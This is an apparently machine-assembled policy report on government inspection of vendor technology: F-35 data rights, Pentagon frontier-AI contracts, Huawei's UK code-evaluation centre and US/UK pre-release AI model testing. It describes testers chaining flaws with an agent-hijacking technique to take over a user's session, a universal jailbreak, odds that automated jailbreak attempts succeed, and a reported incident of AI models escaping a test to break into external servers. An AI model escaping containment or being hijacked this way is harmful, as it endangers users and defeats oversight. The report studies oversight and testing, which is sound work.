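In April 2024 GAO reported that the estimated cost of sustaining the F-35 fleet over its life had risen from $1.1 trillion in 2018 to $1.58 trillion in 2023. Inflation and a longer planned service life explain much of the increase, so missing data can explain at most part of it. In September 2025 GAO reviewed data rights in five weapon programmes, including the F-35, and again linked gaps in those rights to repair delays and dependence on the original manufacturer.

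The government has had similar trouble with the aircraft's software. Mechanics record parts and repairs in a logistics system that Lockheed developed, and its errors kept airworthy aircraft on the ground. GAO found in 2020 that the Department was planning a replacement before it had settled how much of the code and data it would own.

Independent testing suffered too. Some enemy defences are too dense to reproduce on a test range, so the Pentagon's testers needed a realistic simulator. The Department gave up on Lockheed's version in 2015 and had the Navy build one, but the Navy's simulator still had to run Lockheed's software model of the aircraft. The testers finished their simulated missions in September 2023, after Lockheed had delivered hundreds of aircraft. The decision on full-rate production, planned for 2019, came in March 2024. Software ownership was only part of the problem, because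 the simulator was also hard to build.

### Whether demanding more drives companies away

Contractors argue that a company will not invest its own money in a product if the Pentagon can hand the design to a competitor. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, made this case against a proposal to make companies supply repair data, tools and software under all future defence contracts. The Pentagon could have passed the material to any authorised contractor, including the company's direct rivals. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) added that smaller companies would suffer most, and that the Pentagon can already negotiate for whatever it needs.

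In 2017 GAO interviewed a dozen companies that mostly avoided defence work, and worries about intellectual property were among the reasons they gave. They also cited slow contracting, complicated procedures and unstable budgets, so easing the data rules might not have persuaded them to take it on.

The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* argues that a lack of data rights is not what keeps equipment out of service. It cites a GAO study in which missing parts accounted for 70 per cent of the readiness shortfalls of the Bradley armoured vehicle. The institute takes money from defence contractors, though the figure is GAO's. But missing data can itself cause a parts shortage, because without the drawings the Army can't easily ask a second factory to make the part. In December 2024 Congress told the Defense Department to set up a process for reverse engineering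 parts whose data it lacks.

On the other side, POGO, a watchdog group, says that running and maintaining a weapon can account for up to 70 per cent of its total cost. It cites GAO's finding that contractors sometimes deliberately bid low and recover the money through maintenance. If that is common, tighter data rules would raise the initial price and lower maintenance prices, and a company that left the defence market might be one whose low bid would have been offset by later charges.

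Most of the contractors' argument concerns giving designs to other manufacturers, not inspection by a neutral evaluator, which restricted rights already allow. A department could therefore buy inspection rights alone, probably for much less than the right to have a competitor build the product.

Congress has concentrated on repair. According to the Lexington Institute, the House Armed Services Committee wanted government-purpose rights to be the default for technical data and software associated with defence contracts. Negotiators dropped the repair provisions from the annual defence bill in December 2025, even though, according to the Atlantic Council, President Trump, Pentagon officials and members of both parties had supported them. The House committee added a new version to the next year's bill in June 2026, as Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved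 2027 NDAA* (2026) reported. In July, Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) described a letter of complaint from the Marine Corps' second-in-command. In October, Jovovic's *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (2026) still called the question contentious.

### Contracts for frontier models

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. They are two-year "Other Transaction Agreements", according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*. These agreements fall outside most purchasing rules, including the standard data rights clauses, so the parties can negotiate access from scratch. The Pentagon could have asked for the models' weights, for the right to test each new version, or for a copy to be held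 in escrow by a third party.

The public knows little about what the Pentagon obtained. The Intercept sued for the contracts and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that all four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. OpenAI's contract gained a section on "System Oversight" in February 2026, when the company agreed to put its models on classified networks, but the Pentagon blacked out the section's entire text. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which might contain one.

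OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes some of the contract's terms. It describes a service that runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI operating and updating the safety filters and cleared OpenAI staff involved. The Department may use the service "for all lawful purposes". The contract also refers to a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The published passages do not specify who would do that testing or how much of the model the testers could see.

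This arrangement mainly lets the vendor inspect the customer. OpenAI writes that running the service itself lets it verify independently that the Department is keeping to the agreed limits. A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so it presumably holds a copy of the weights, but hosting the file does not give the Department a right to open it. The arrangement also complicates testing. If OpenAI can update the filters at any time, a test result from March may not describe the system officers are using in June. A contract could require the vendor to keep the tested version available and to announce changes, much as New Jersey's court required public notice of changes to the Alcotest.

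The model that the military uses may also differ from the one that everyone else tests. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), one contract document listed the testing and refinement of OpenAI "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates" among the company's deliverables. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they ever agreed to that wording and call the document a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The later contract has a section under the same heading, but its text is fully redacted. If the Department does use a model that refuses less often, test results for the public version, including those from the government's own pre-release testing, may not apply to it.

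As far as the public record shows, Anthropic's dispute with the Department was about how its models could be used, not about inspection. The company wanted its contract to prohibit their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Department insisted on being allowed to use them for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge overturned that designation in August 2026, but a second one under another law was still before the D.C. Circuit in mid-September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the Department had by then moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other companies' models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

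The episode shows how much a buyer can do when it has alternatives. Michael is a party to the dispute, but he had a point when he called relying on a single model a mistake. The Pentagon replaced most of a supplier's classified work within months, which it could not do with the maker of the F-35. By May it had signed agreements on classified AI work with eight companies (DefenseScoop 2026). It could use the same leverage to obtain test rights. Each change of model also requires new testing, because results for one company's model are weak evidence about another's.

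Officials have been reluctant to discuss that testing. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the Department should have acknowledged more plainly that it would work with the four companies to understand how they test and attack their own models. Even that would mostly mean reviewing the companies' processes, much as the FAA does with Boeing. Ordinary users can't test the models thoroughly themselves. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil, the Department's unclassified AI platform, offered no way to connect other programs to its models. A tester working through a chat window can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that an automated test would send.

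A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The reports would give the Department more documents from the companies, but it would still need to negotiate the right to run its own tests on the version in service, ideally before it signs the next round of contracts.

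## Huawei in Britain: a government-supervised centre reading a vendor's code

Private phone companies bought the Huawei equipment that worried British officials, so the government had no purchase contract in which to demand access. BT chose Huawei for a major network upgrade in the early 2000s, and other operators followed. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed that the company would open a centre in Britain where security-cleared staff could examine its products and source code.

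### Who ran the centre and what they saw

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, employed the staff and paid for everything. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, the centre's primary duty was nonetheless to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Huawei drafted the job description for his successor, a GCHQ official chaired the interviews and Huawei ratified the choice. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and some recruits resigned when they saw the questionnaires. The centre grew from 25 people in 2014 to 38 at the end of 2018.

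As at Boeing, the people who read the source code were the company's own employees, and the code stayed on Huawei's premises. Huawei's headquarters accredited the centre's newer building to hold all of the company's source code. The staff could do far more than the defence experts to whom Draeger and Cybergenetics had offered a supervised look. They kept the code, wrote their own tools to search it and returned to it when they had new questions. They tested some products in isolation and others inside replicas of a particular operator's network.

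The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, decided which Huawei products mattered to national security and approved the evaluation centre's yearly programme, so Huawei did not control what the centre examined. From 2012 the evaluation centre reported each flaw to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. It could withhold details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei while operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

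In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called for closer supervision of the centre by GCHQ, and in early 2014 the government set up an Oversight Board. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei and phone companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say.

The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major concerns. Their minor findings show how a vendor that pays for its own inspector might influence it. In the first audit, they found that Huawei's British management had been setting the centre's staff bonuses without its managers reviewing them. In 2020 a contractual matter limited NCSC's freedom to choose products, and the board objected.

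The board published its annual reports without a confidential annex, and its members, including Huawei's executives, unanimously agreed on each one. Members had to keep company information confidential, so Huawei could have resisted publication. The reports nevertheless contain far more technical detail than the public gets about an American voting machine.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

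In 2015 the board advised the government that the centre had met its obligation to show that the risks from Huawei's equipment were "sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion in its *Annual Report 2016* (2016) and in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). In 2016 it said that it was very challenging to prove that the reviewed source code produced the binaries in British networks, but that the early work was promising.

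The centre had first tried to prove this in 2011, but it could not have succeeded because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only part of the source code, chosen according to the features British operators had bought. Much of that code never went into the finished products, so the staff also had to write tools to pick out the relevant parts. Huawei promised complete code in December 2016 and finished resending it a year later. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

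Having the complete code was not enough, because Huawei could not reliably build the same binary twice, as the HCSEC Oversight Board had already reported in 2017. The board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes tests that found this fault in four products from different parts of the company. The board now said it could offer only limited assurance. Engineers eventually got one of the four, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on software versions that their networks did not have.

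The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* was harsher. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. Some were basic, such as default passwords and memory errors that an attacker could trigger from a public network.

To see how Huawei managed software from other suppliers, NCSC's engineers chose a component themselves during a visit to Shanghai and had Huawei's staff query the live development database. They picked OpenSSL, a free and widely used library that encrypts network traffic. Huawei's rules allowed an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws. The centre then compared two major versions of the software for a 4G base station:

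| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier software | Later software |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 versions | 6, from 2 versions |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 versions | 17, from 3 versions |
| Fragments | From 10 versions | From the same 10 versions |

Duplication matters because fixing a flaw in one copy leaves it in the others. The later software was much tidier, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

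Huawei's own rules required programmers to use copying functions that check whether the data will fit in the space available. Without that check, a program can write more data than the space can hold, which is what caused the Alcotest's third-breath error. In the binary for a part of the base station that handles outside traffic, the centre found more than 600 calls to copying functions without the check, about 11 per cent of the calls of that type. In the source code it found definitions that turned a call to a safe function into a call to an unsafe one, so anyone reading the main program would have seen the safe name and missed the unsafe call. NCSC suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

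The board based its verdict on the missing link between source code and binaries, the poor engineering, and the lack of a credible plan to fix either. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software, but NCSC saw this as only a budget for activities not yet specified. The board could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had given British officials and operators a fairly good understanding of the defects. The board stressed that its verdict concerned Britain's ability to manage the risks over the long term, and that it had not found that British networks had become less secure.

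The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) repeated the earlier verdict. The centre had reported significantly more vulnerabilities in 2019 than in 2018, although the board gave no total. NCSC attributed the rise to the centre's growing skill and a few badly written components, not to a further decline in quality. In one case, Huawei fixed critical flaws in broadband equipment on time but added a command that switched off other protective checks.

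By then, the centre had matched source code to binaries for eight product builds. But each match was a special project for Britain, so NCSC doubted that Huawei would continue the work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) credited Huawei with repairing every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020 and with good progress in replacing an outdated operating system, but it found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

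### Why two honest builds can differ

To check build equivalence, which the board called binary equivalence, reviewers compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary the vendor distributes. Identical files have identical hashes, but two builds of the same source code often differ even when no one has tampered with them, and differences can arise at every stage of the build.

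Building a large product requires its source files and libraries from other suppliers, some of which may arrive already compiled or exist only on one engineer's computer. If nobody has documented these libraries, the reviewer's build will either fail or use another version and produce a different program. Huawei had components with the same version number but significantly different contents.

The compiler then translates the files. It may choose different machine instructions for the same line of source code if its version or settings change. Some compilers give varying results on the same computer, for example because they work on several files at once and store the results in whatever order they finish. Huawei used outdated tools with this fault, and other tools whose output depended on settings left in the computer's environment.

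The computer used to compile a program can also affect the result. Huawei compiled its products on virtual machines, which are simulated computers, without first clearing out source code and other files left over from earlier builds. If a compiler finds an old copy of a file before the current one, it may use the old copy, so the finished program can depend on what someone built there earlier.

Finally, the build tools package the results and often add the date and time, so even two otherwise identical builds will have different hashes.

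Suppose an update contains 1,000 files, each with a timestamp, and somebody has secretly altered one. A reviewer who rebuilds the update a day later will find 1,000 mismatched hashes and cannot tell from them which file was altered. The reviewer can remove the timestamps and compare the files again, but other differences may remain. The Banbury centre accepted binaries that were equivalent but not identical, so somebody had to be able to explain every remaining difference.

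Engineers solve this with reproducible builds. They record the exact version of every tool and component, start each build on a clean machine, replace the current time with a fixed date, put the files in a fixed order and use a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. The vendor and the reviewer can then build the software separately and get identical files. In the example, the reviewer would find 999 matches and one mismatch, and know which file to investigate. The reviewer still has to leave the vendor's digital signature out of the comparison, because they do not have the key that produces it.

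Reproducible builds will not reveal a tampered compiler if the vendor and the reviewer both use it, because they will produce the same tampered program. Somebody must also check that the equipment in the network is running the matched file, and attestation can help with this on suitable hardware. The EAC's trusted build avoids the comparison by having the laboratory compile the voting software itself, but that would be harder for a telecoms company that supplies frequent updates to operators in many countries. NCSC also cautioned that matching source code to a binary does not show whether the code is well written or secure.

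A competent software company can do all of this. Congress's auditors matched source code to binaries for Florida's voting machines, though these were much simpler products. NCSC regarded the ability to trace a binary back to its source code as a normal by-product of modern software engineering. Huawei's difficulty therefore hindered the review and was also evidence about the company's engineering.

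### Did the access work?

NCSC argued in 2019 and 2020 that finding these problems showed the arrangement was working properly, because the centre had exposed bad engineering that Huawei's customers had not found, and operators could use its reports to protect their networks. The Strategist, an Australian policy website, was more sceptical. It credited the centre with making Huawei's products more secure, but pointed out that much of the testing might be irrelevant if the code in Banbury did not match the equipment in use.

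NCSC has the better argument about the quality of Huawei's software. The centre counted unsafe functions in a binary, so the count did not depend on trusting the source code. It also tested equipment in replicas of real networks. Discovering that Huawei could not reproduce its own products took the code, the build tools and several years of work, so inspectors on a short visit to a reading room would probably have missed it.

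The sceptics have the better argument on deliberate sabotage. Anyone who wanted to plant a hidden command could have added it during the build and left the source code in Banbury clean. NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it had found, but without build equivalence the centre could not rule out additions that it never saw. A hostile government might not have needed to plant anything, since any attacker with enough access could have exploited the ordinary flaws.

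The board's early verdicts are harder to defend. It reported that the risks were sufficiently mitigated when the centre had only incomplete code and could not match it to the binaries. British officials had first demanded better control of Huawei's software versions and build tools in 2010. In 2016 the centre sent NCSC an account of many of the build problems, and Huawei rejected that account. If the government had made build equivalence a condition of approval from the start, it would have discovered the problem when it had more leverage and British networks held less Huawei equipment.

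The board could not stop anyone from buying Huawei products. NCSC could tell the company how to repair equipment already in use, and did so in one case in 2019, but considered this an emergency measure. Huawei fixed many specific faults after the centre reported them, but was much slower to change how it wrote software, which would have cost far more and affected customers everywhere.

### The decision to remove Huawei

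*UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Skadden, observed that the board's findings added technical weight to American warnings about the company. Judging by the dates, though, the centre's findings were probably not why Britain expelled Huawei.

On 28 January 2020, after two reports offering only limited assurance, the British government decided that operators could keep using high-risk suppliers under restrictions. In Huawei's case, one condition was that the Banbury centre continue its work. In May, the United States tightened its export rules to restrict Huawei's access to chips made abroad with American technology. On 14 July, the British government announced that operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027, and NCSC advised them to stop buying certain products. The board says it had no input into the 2020 decisions.

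NCSC was concerned that the new American rules would make it impossible to give enough assurance about some products. Huawei had already begun replacing American components in 2019, and the centre expected to need much more effort to examine the new hardware. Even limited assurance depended mainly on the centre's knowledge of the old products, and redesigns would have made much of that knowledge obsolete. The engineering defects probably made this loss harder for NCSC to absorb, but the American rules prompted the change of policy.

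The sanctions also delayed the centre's purchases of testing equipment, because the centre, as part of Huawei's British company, was on the American trade blacklist. In November 2020 Huawei and NCSC moved it into a separate company that was still ultimately owned by Huawei but was not on the list. The government continued to require the centre's work for as long as operators ran Huawei equipment, which would be for years after the July announcement.

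## Government testing of unreleased AI models in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain each have a specialist body that tests unreleased frontier AI models. Government employees do the testing, whereas in Banbury Huawei's own employees read the company's source code under government supervision. Both bodies rely on voluntary agreements, and their testers see only what a developer agrees to show them.

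Britain tests unreleased AI models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order by President Biden. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name it kept through mid-2026. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

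### What CAISI receives

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may evaluate models before and after their public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Staff from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can ask a model questions that they could not enter on a company's public website.

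Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators see what an attacker would gain by getting past them. An evaluator testing only the finished product could miss this risk. If a trick gets past a model's safeguards once in 200 tries, and the tries are independent, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only refusals, while an attacker who automates a thousand attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

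The drawback of testing a model without its safeguards is that the tested model is deliberately different from the one on sale. Its score on a hacking test doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, so someone has to test those separately on the finished product, and again whenever the developer changes them.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised CAISI as the right home for voluntary cooperation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a sustained collaboration in which the company helps improve the testing methods. This is sensible because Microsoft knows its systems best, but it also lets the company help design the tests of its own models.

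### How far the testers could see

NIST's announcement does not mention model weights or access to a model's internal activity. Two developers gave more detail in September 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had given the British institute versions of its models that refuse far fewer requests, unpublished information about its safeguards, and the written reasoning of its biological misuse monitor. The testers could also switch individual protections on and off. Anthropic wrote that it had given both institutes versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the scores its filters assigned to each exchange.

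The testers combined black-box testing with the developer's own documents and controls that no user has. Neither company described handing over weights or letting the testers observe a model's internal calculations, so the publicly described access fell short of what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box. The classified tests may involve more access.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, so that CAISI's staff could learn how it was built. The staff then attacked the released version and found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections stood in the way. CAISI bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the agent's session and impersonate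 the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any question, and that it restructured its safeguards as a result.

Both accounts come from the vendors, who choose what to publish. Even so, they resemble the California voting machine review more than the earlier laboratory reports, because the government's testers were trying to break the product.

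### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave most of the responsibility for testing frontier models to other agencies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things, in consultation with NIST and others.

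The first was to build a classified set of benchmarks that measure AI models' ability at advanced hacking and cyber defence, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The second was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help them select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model before the general public.

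The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners. That is about 21 working days, close to the minimum that the European code of practice sets for most evaluations, but the American figure is a maximum. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

To protect developers' secrets, the order calls for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, computer security, untrustworthy insiders and intellectual property, and for limits on how officials may use or disclose what they receive. It leaves the rules themselves to the framework. It also does not define access, which could mean anything from a connection to the company's servers to a copy of the weights. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if an official leaked a model. Only prosecutors can enforce the Trade Secrets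 Act. The developer's best protection would be a written promise of secrecy, in the framework or a separate agreement, which could support a claim for compensation under the *Monsanto* ruling.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would also be an attractive target for hackers. It lists ways the scheme could miss dangerous models: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify on its score, even though CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons.

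Under another clause, nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models, but the order leaves intact any authority that agencies already have under other laws.

### How voluntary it was

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used one of those other laws to send Anthropic a directive under export control rules. Within ninety minutes, the company had suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the government had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. The government first allowed Mythos 5 back only for organisations that agencies had chosen, then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

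Other developers cooperated before release. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model early, as Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The companies may have wanted the help, but a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products in an afternoon has a strong reason to volunteer. *The Many Open Questions*, an article by Conner (2026) for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The description fits the summer of 2026 fairly well, although no developer needed a formal permit.

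### A rulebook that outsiders cannot read

The White House met its deadline. On 3 August an official told reporters that the framework was complete, but would not describe its contents or name the companies that had seen it. The order had classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. The official's only explanation was that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

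Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on meetings the White House held the next day. They told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the government would store models in high-security environments, let only a limited number of employees use them and keep detailed logs of who did.

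If "store" means what it appears to, the government would hold a copy of a closed model's weights but might have no right to study them, as on the Pentagon's classified networks. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That would keep the tested version close to the one on sale, but it leaves the developer little time to fix any problems the testers find.

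Companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but smaller laboratories could not see the rules they might have to follow. The government is keeping these rules secret, whereas in the older cases the vendor's product was secret but the rules for judging it were mostly public. Anyone can read the EAC's manual for certifying voting machines or the FAA's guidelines on aircraft software.

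The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the benchmarks, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack most worry American officials. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepted that argument for the benchmarks but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Publishing a time limit, an eligibility rule or the terms of a non-disclosure agreement would help an attacker very little. Changes to the document would justify delaying publication by weeks, but they are a weaker reason after four months.

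More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

### The lawsuit and the thirty records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the text, the names of the companies taking part, the terms and the legal basis, but explicitly excluded the classified benchmarks. Protect Democracy argued that the information would soon be out of date, since the government applies the framework to each new model and developers release new ones every few weeks or months.

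The group contrasted the government's silence with the response to a July accident in which OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and the outside evaluators it had invited each published a detailed account of what went wrong. Other evaluators could learn from those reports but could not find out whether the government's review looks for that kind of failure.

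The government released 132 pages in mid-September, which the AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as a disclosure that was only "very partly" made. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied for all four agencies that it would withhold everything it had found in those categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

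| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privileged government communications) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, which the government cites for its legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3, 4 (trade secrets and confidential commercial information) |

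The government claimed Exemption 4 only for the last group, saying that the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists the companies had submitted. That claim is plausible under the Supreme Court's 2019 test, since companies commonly keep such lists private. But the emails also record the government's own choices about who gets early access to powerful models. None of the listed records appears to describe how any model works, so trade secrets in the usual sense explain very little of the secrecy.

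The exemption claims for the framework itself look weaker. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, but an official had described the framework as unclassified in August, though officials may have classified some or all of it afterwards. The Exemption 3 claim rests on a 2015 law that protects cyber-threat information companies share with the government, which does not obviously include rules the government wrote. Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies, but the White House had gone through the framework with AI companies. The government could answer that the version in its files differs from the one those companies saw. As of early November, no court was known to have ruled on any of these claims. A judge who doubts them can read the records privately.

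The first email clearing partners is from late June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could use unreleased models before they had finished writing the rules. The index also lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same order created, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

### Who checks the NSA

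Publication would not show whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. On the day of the signing, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but thought that giving one official so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent" (PBS's *Trump signs executive order*).

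Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmarks. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

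Unlike voting machine laboratories and Boeing's delegated reviewers, the research centres would take no money from the companies they judge. But most of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and this would leave them with a different conflict of interest. They would be well placed to catch a technical mistake in a benchmark, but less well placed to report that officials had cleared a favoured company too easily. Published criteria would help more with that, because a company that the government had turned down could point to the rule it met.

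### What CAISI still publishes

A week after the order, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing internally. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the sources said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction, and that some officials thought the order assigned other agencies work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

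On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that published findings help other researchers, citing CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

CAISI continued to publish evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that CAISI finished assessing on 8 July and considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. A joint report with the British institute on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed later that month, and then one on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. CAISI also kept publishing guidance on testing methods, but NIST's list of CAISI publications up to December 2026 includes no evaluation of an American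 model since May.

The reported pause therefore either applied only to American models or did not last. The pause may have changed less than the headlines suggested, because CAISI had published little about American models before June. In late 2024 it and the British institute issued joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since then, its published evaluations of particular models have mostly been of Chinese ones. Only a handful of the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI had completed by May are public.

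CAISI publishes results for open-weight models, which any competent laboratory could download and test itself, but almost nothing about closed models, where outsiders most need the government's findings.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the director's job after four days in the spring, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, and a White House official blamed coordination problems (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Companies may hesitate to show their most valuable secrets to an agency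 whose managers change every few months. Inspections also depend heavily on experienced staff, as the FAA's difficulties with Boeing showed.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

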